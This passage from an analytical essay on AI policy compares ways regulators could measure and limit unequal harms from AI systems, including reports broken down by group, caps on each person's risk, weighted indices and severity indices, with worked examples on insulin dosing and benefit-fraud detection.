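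*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch system that wrongly found thousands of families to be defrauding the childcare benefits scheme. Putting such a mistake right takes several steps, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Recourse stops the harm, for instance by restarting the payments. Repair corrects it, which here would include deleting the fraud accusation from the family's record. Reparation compensates the family for what it went through in the meantime, and prevention would have avoided the mistake.

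Hopkins and colleagues argue that the way companies build AI makes all of this harder. The city may have bought its system from a vendor that adapted another company's model using a third company's data. Each company can blame the others, and a family that has lost its income would struggle to find out which one is at fault.

Compensation matters less if people agreed to a risk because they expected to benefit from it. In A, every patient's risk falls from 1.5% to 1%, so each has a reason to accept the new system. A kidney patient in D would have a reason to refuse, because their risk rises from 1.5% to 20% and they don't benefit from the other patients' gains.

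However, consent cannot be an absolute requirement. Almost any road or power station puts somebody at slightly greater risk without benefiting them, and little would get built if every such person had a veto. The argument is strongest where the added risk is large, the people who bear it gain nothing and protecting them is cheap, as it is for the kidney patients.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

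AI experts think this separation between gains and risks is common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. They assessed 24 kinds of risk and rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various parties were and how responsible each was for dealing with the risk.

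| Typical median rating | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI who need not use it | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

The experts rated users about as vulnerable as other affected people, and governments, regulators and standards bodies about as responsible as developers. They rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data the least vulnerable, typically giving them a 2. The experts agreed most about extreme cases. At least 90% of answers were within one point of the median in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability was 5, but in only 14% of cases where it was 3.

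These are opinions about broad roles, not measurements of harm. "Affected people" includes both a billionaire whose photograph appears in a fake video and a tenant whom a screening model turns away, so a regulator cannot learn from the study which members of the public need protection. Its severity scale also leaves out who suffers. Like the casualty thresholds in state laws, it counts deaths or dollars, and it puts anything from 1 to 99 casualties in the same category. The study shows something about distribution only because the researchers asked about vulnerability separately.

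Saeri and colleagues note that the public is also most vulnerable to failures of aircraft and medicines, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. In those industries, mandatory standards and liability give those responsible a reason to act. For AI, these are new or missing, and a developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others.

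The same incentive discourages developers from measuring who is harmed. Testing on a small group costs money, and if the test finds a problem, the developer has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Raman and colleagues cite cases in which publicity overcame this reluctance. Audits that revealed racial disparities led police forces to suspend predictive systems or change how they used them, and other audits led companies to change their models. But they call these a handful of examples and stress that disclosure guarantees nothing unless people can also obtain redress.

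### Redistribution through taxes

Economists have a well-known objection to regulators favoring the poor. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that governments should choose the most efficient legal rules and redistribute through taxes and benefits. Any rule that takes more from people as their income rises discourages work, just as an income tax does, but a redistributive legal rule also distorts the activity it governs. If courts made rich drivers pay more than the damage they caused, rich people would work slightly less and also drive too cautiously or too little. An income tax that redistributed the same amount would also make them work slightly less, but it wouldn't distort their driving.

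By this argument, the city should adopt the benefit-checking system and compensate the families. Suppose the tax system wastes 30 cents for every dollar it delivers. Paying the 100 families a total of $1 million then costs $1.3 million, or $13 per household, which leaves each household with a gain of $7. Everyone is at least as well off as before. If the city rejects the system because of its distributional weights, it gives up the gain that could have paid for the compensation.

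However, taxes and benefits depend on income, not on whether an algorithm made a mistake. If the city has 20,000 families on half the median income, giving each of them $10,000 would cost $200 million. To pay only the 100 who were wronged, the city has to know who they are, and a distributional report would supply that information. Kaplow and Shavell's argument therefore counts against using weights in the decision, but not against collecting the data.

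Supporters of weights also reply that legislatures rarely make the transfers that the argument assumes. This is true, but the politics that prevent transfers can also remove the weights. The weights in the revised Circular A-4 lasted less than 15 months, and a transfer that people already received might have been harder to abolish.

The objection that the tax system should handle redistribution is persuasive for small financial losses that differ mainly between rich and poor. If an AI pricing tool costs low-income shoppers a few dollars a year, adjusting a tax credit is simpler than redesigning the tool. The objection is much weaker for deaths, wrongful accusations and other concentrated harms. A tax credit cannot bring back a kidney patient who dies, and even if a credit were large enough to compensate for the risk, the tax office cannot identify the patients who face it.

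### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and people may die while they wait for a useful system. Suppose a hospital network could prevent ten deaths a month by using an AI system that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a regulator requires another three months of tests because there is little evidence about pregnant patients, about 30 people will die whom the system could have saved, even if the tests then show that it works equally well for every group.

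However, the regulator can let the network start using the system for everyone else while it continues testing it for pregnant patients. If pregnant patients are 5% of those who would benefit, this reduces the expected deaths from the delay from 30 to about 1.5. The remaining expected deaths would all be among pregnant patients, the group with the least evidence. That is also an inequality, so the network should prioritize the tests for them. Under Article 9, providers are already expected to evaluate information gathered after release, which makes a staged approach easier.

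Delaying testing can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The EU postponed its duties on hiring systems by 16 months because the standards were late. In the meantime, employers can use these systems without the Act's risk management, and any applicants the systems wrongly reject will bear the harm. The objection that testing causes delay is therefore strongest when a system's benefits are large and well established and every subgroup test must be finished before release. It is weak against testing a system that is already in use, or one that saves its owner money without saving lives.

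### Contested groups, sensitive data and gaming

Reporting harm by group requires someone to define the groups. Nikiforov's *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments* identified the lack of a clear definition of "group" as a key challenge when legislators proposed adding the idea to the Act. Article 27 leaves the choice of groups to the organization that will use the system, which could choose categories so broad that they hide the harm, as reporting by sex would hide harm to kidney patients. A regulator can limit this by publishing a minimum list of groups before anyone sees the results, and by adding to it when complaints reveal a new problem. But any list leaves out some people's concerns, and experts have no special authority to settle disagreements about which to include.

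The need for sensitive data is a practical obstacle to tracking who bears the harm. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets providers of high-risk systems process data on characteristics such as race, religion and health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized records, would not work. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. The permission also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and makers of other AI systems and models, but it does not require them to look for bias.

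The ban on sharing protects privacy but makes independent checking harder, because an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own totals. But age, sex and income are not among the EU's special categories of data, so a company can compare results by these characteristics under the ordinary privacy rules. For a chatbot, testers can use invented user profiles instead of real people's data. The privacy objection is therefore strongest where the relevant characteristic is rare and sensitive, and where the tester needs real outcomes.

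Companies can also improve their reported results without helping anyone. The city with the transcription system could send every Tigrinya call to a queue for human interpreters and report no machine errors in Tigrinya, although those callers might wait longer for an ambulance. Making the best-served group worse off would also narrow the reported gap. To detect both tricks, the regulator needs to know each group's absolute results, how many people the system did not serve, and what happened to those people.

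Providers can game the AI Act even more simply by avoiding its high-risk rules. A provider can decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register their systems, but that legislators kept the requirement in a simplified form. FRA wants authorities to apply the exemption narrowly and monitor its use. Gaming is a good reason to distrust any single score, but it doesn't justify returning to the average, which a company can improve by concentrating on its easiest and most numerous users.

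### Four designs compared

Regulators could require results broken down by group, a limit on each person's risk, a weighted index, or an index of harm severity. The table applies the first three to the insulin system. It assumes that the sensor wearers in B are no more likely than others to have kidney disease. A real regulator would probably consider even a 1% risk of death too high, so the 5% limit is only for comparing the designs.

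| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported risk for kidney patients | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Reported risk for other patients | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Limit of 5% on any patient's risk | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Weighted index: equal risk that would be as bad | 1% | 18% | 1% | 1.6% |

The report by group shows the problem in D but not in B, because nobody thought to list sensor wearers as a group. It keeps each group's results separate, so readers who disagree about fairness can all use it. Raman and colleagues favor gathering information over prescribing fair outcomes for general-purpose models, since nobody can foresee all the settings in which people will use them. They would ask companies that supply models to disclose whom they supply, but want to limit the burden on small firms. The weakness of a report by group is that a company can publish an alarming figure without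 changing what it does.

A limit on individual risk catches B as well as D and does not depend on how anyone groups people, although the assessor must still estimate each person's risk. The limit must apply to people rather than requests. Abbas and colleagues set their ceilings on severe language model failures per request. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving fatal advice on each request, a chronically ill user who makes 1,000 requests faces a risk of about 1%.

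A rigid limit can also hurt the people it should protect. If manual dosing gave kidney patients a 25% risk instead of 1.5%, Deployment D would reduce their risk to 20%, but a 5% limit would forbid it. A better rule would allow a system to exceed the limit if it makes the most exposed people safer than any available alternative. Because A and C both pass the limit, a regulator worried about large accidents needs a separate limit on them.

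The weighted index in the table is the Kolm–Pollak formula with a parameter of 5, which gives more weight to higher individual risks. Unlike a limit, it can compare options when protecting the most exposed people causes more deaths elsewhere. If an improved version of D put only 40 kidney patients at a 20% risk, expected deaths would fall to eight. The index would rate this as equivalent to a 1.3% risk for everyone, which is worse than A, even though A has two more expected deaths, because A spreads the risk. The ranking reverses if the parameter is below about 2.3. A regulator that publishes only the final score therefore hides the moral judgment involved in choosing the parameter. Abbas and colleagues recommend showing results across a range of values when nobody has agreed on an exchange rate between cost and utility, and the same practice would suit this parameter.

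The severity index in *AI Harmonics* has a different purpose. For each type of harm, it measures how concentrated AI incidents are across levels of severity. Vei and colleagues object that companies usually assess risk from their own point of view and seldom consult the people who are harmed, so they start from a public database of incidents, which annotators have sorted by type and severity of harm. Because distress and lost reputation are hard to quantify, the method uses only the order of the severity levels and calculates a version of the Gini coefficient for each type of harm. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, and the ranking of harms stayed stable when the researchers varied the order of severity and the number of annotations.

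This is useful for deciding which types of harm to investigate first, especially when nobody has reliable figures. But the index measures how harm is concentrated across severity levels, not across people. Vei and colleagues explain that, on ranked data, their index is a linear transformation of an older one that averages severity ranks. It therefore depends on how serious the incidents are, and cannot distinguish ten deaths among sensor wearers from ten among randomly chosen patients. A database of known incidents may also leave out people who never learn that an algorithm harmed them or have nobody to report it for them.

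The other three designs work better together. For D, the health service would learn from a report by group that kidney patients face a 20% risk, and the limit would require it to keep them on manual dosing or find something safer. Expected deaths would fall from 10 to 0.75 without anyone choosing a weight. The regulator would need the weighted index only for harder cases. One example is the improved version of D if manual dosing were no longer available, where sparing 40 kidney patients a 20% risk would mean two more deaths on average.
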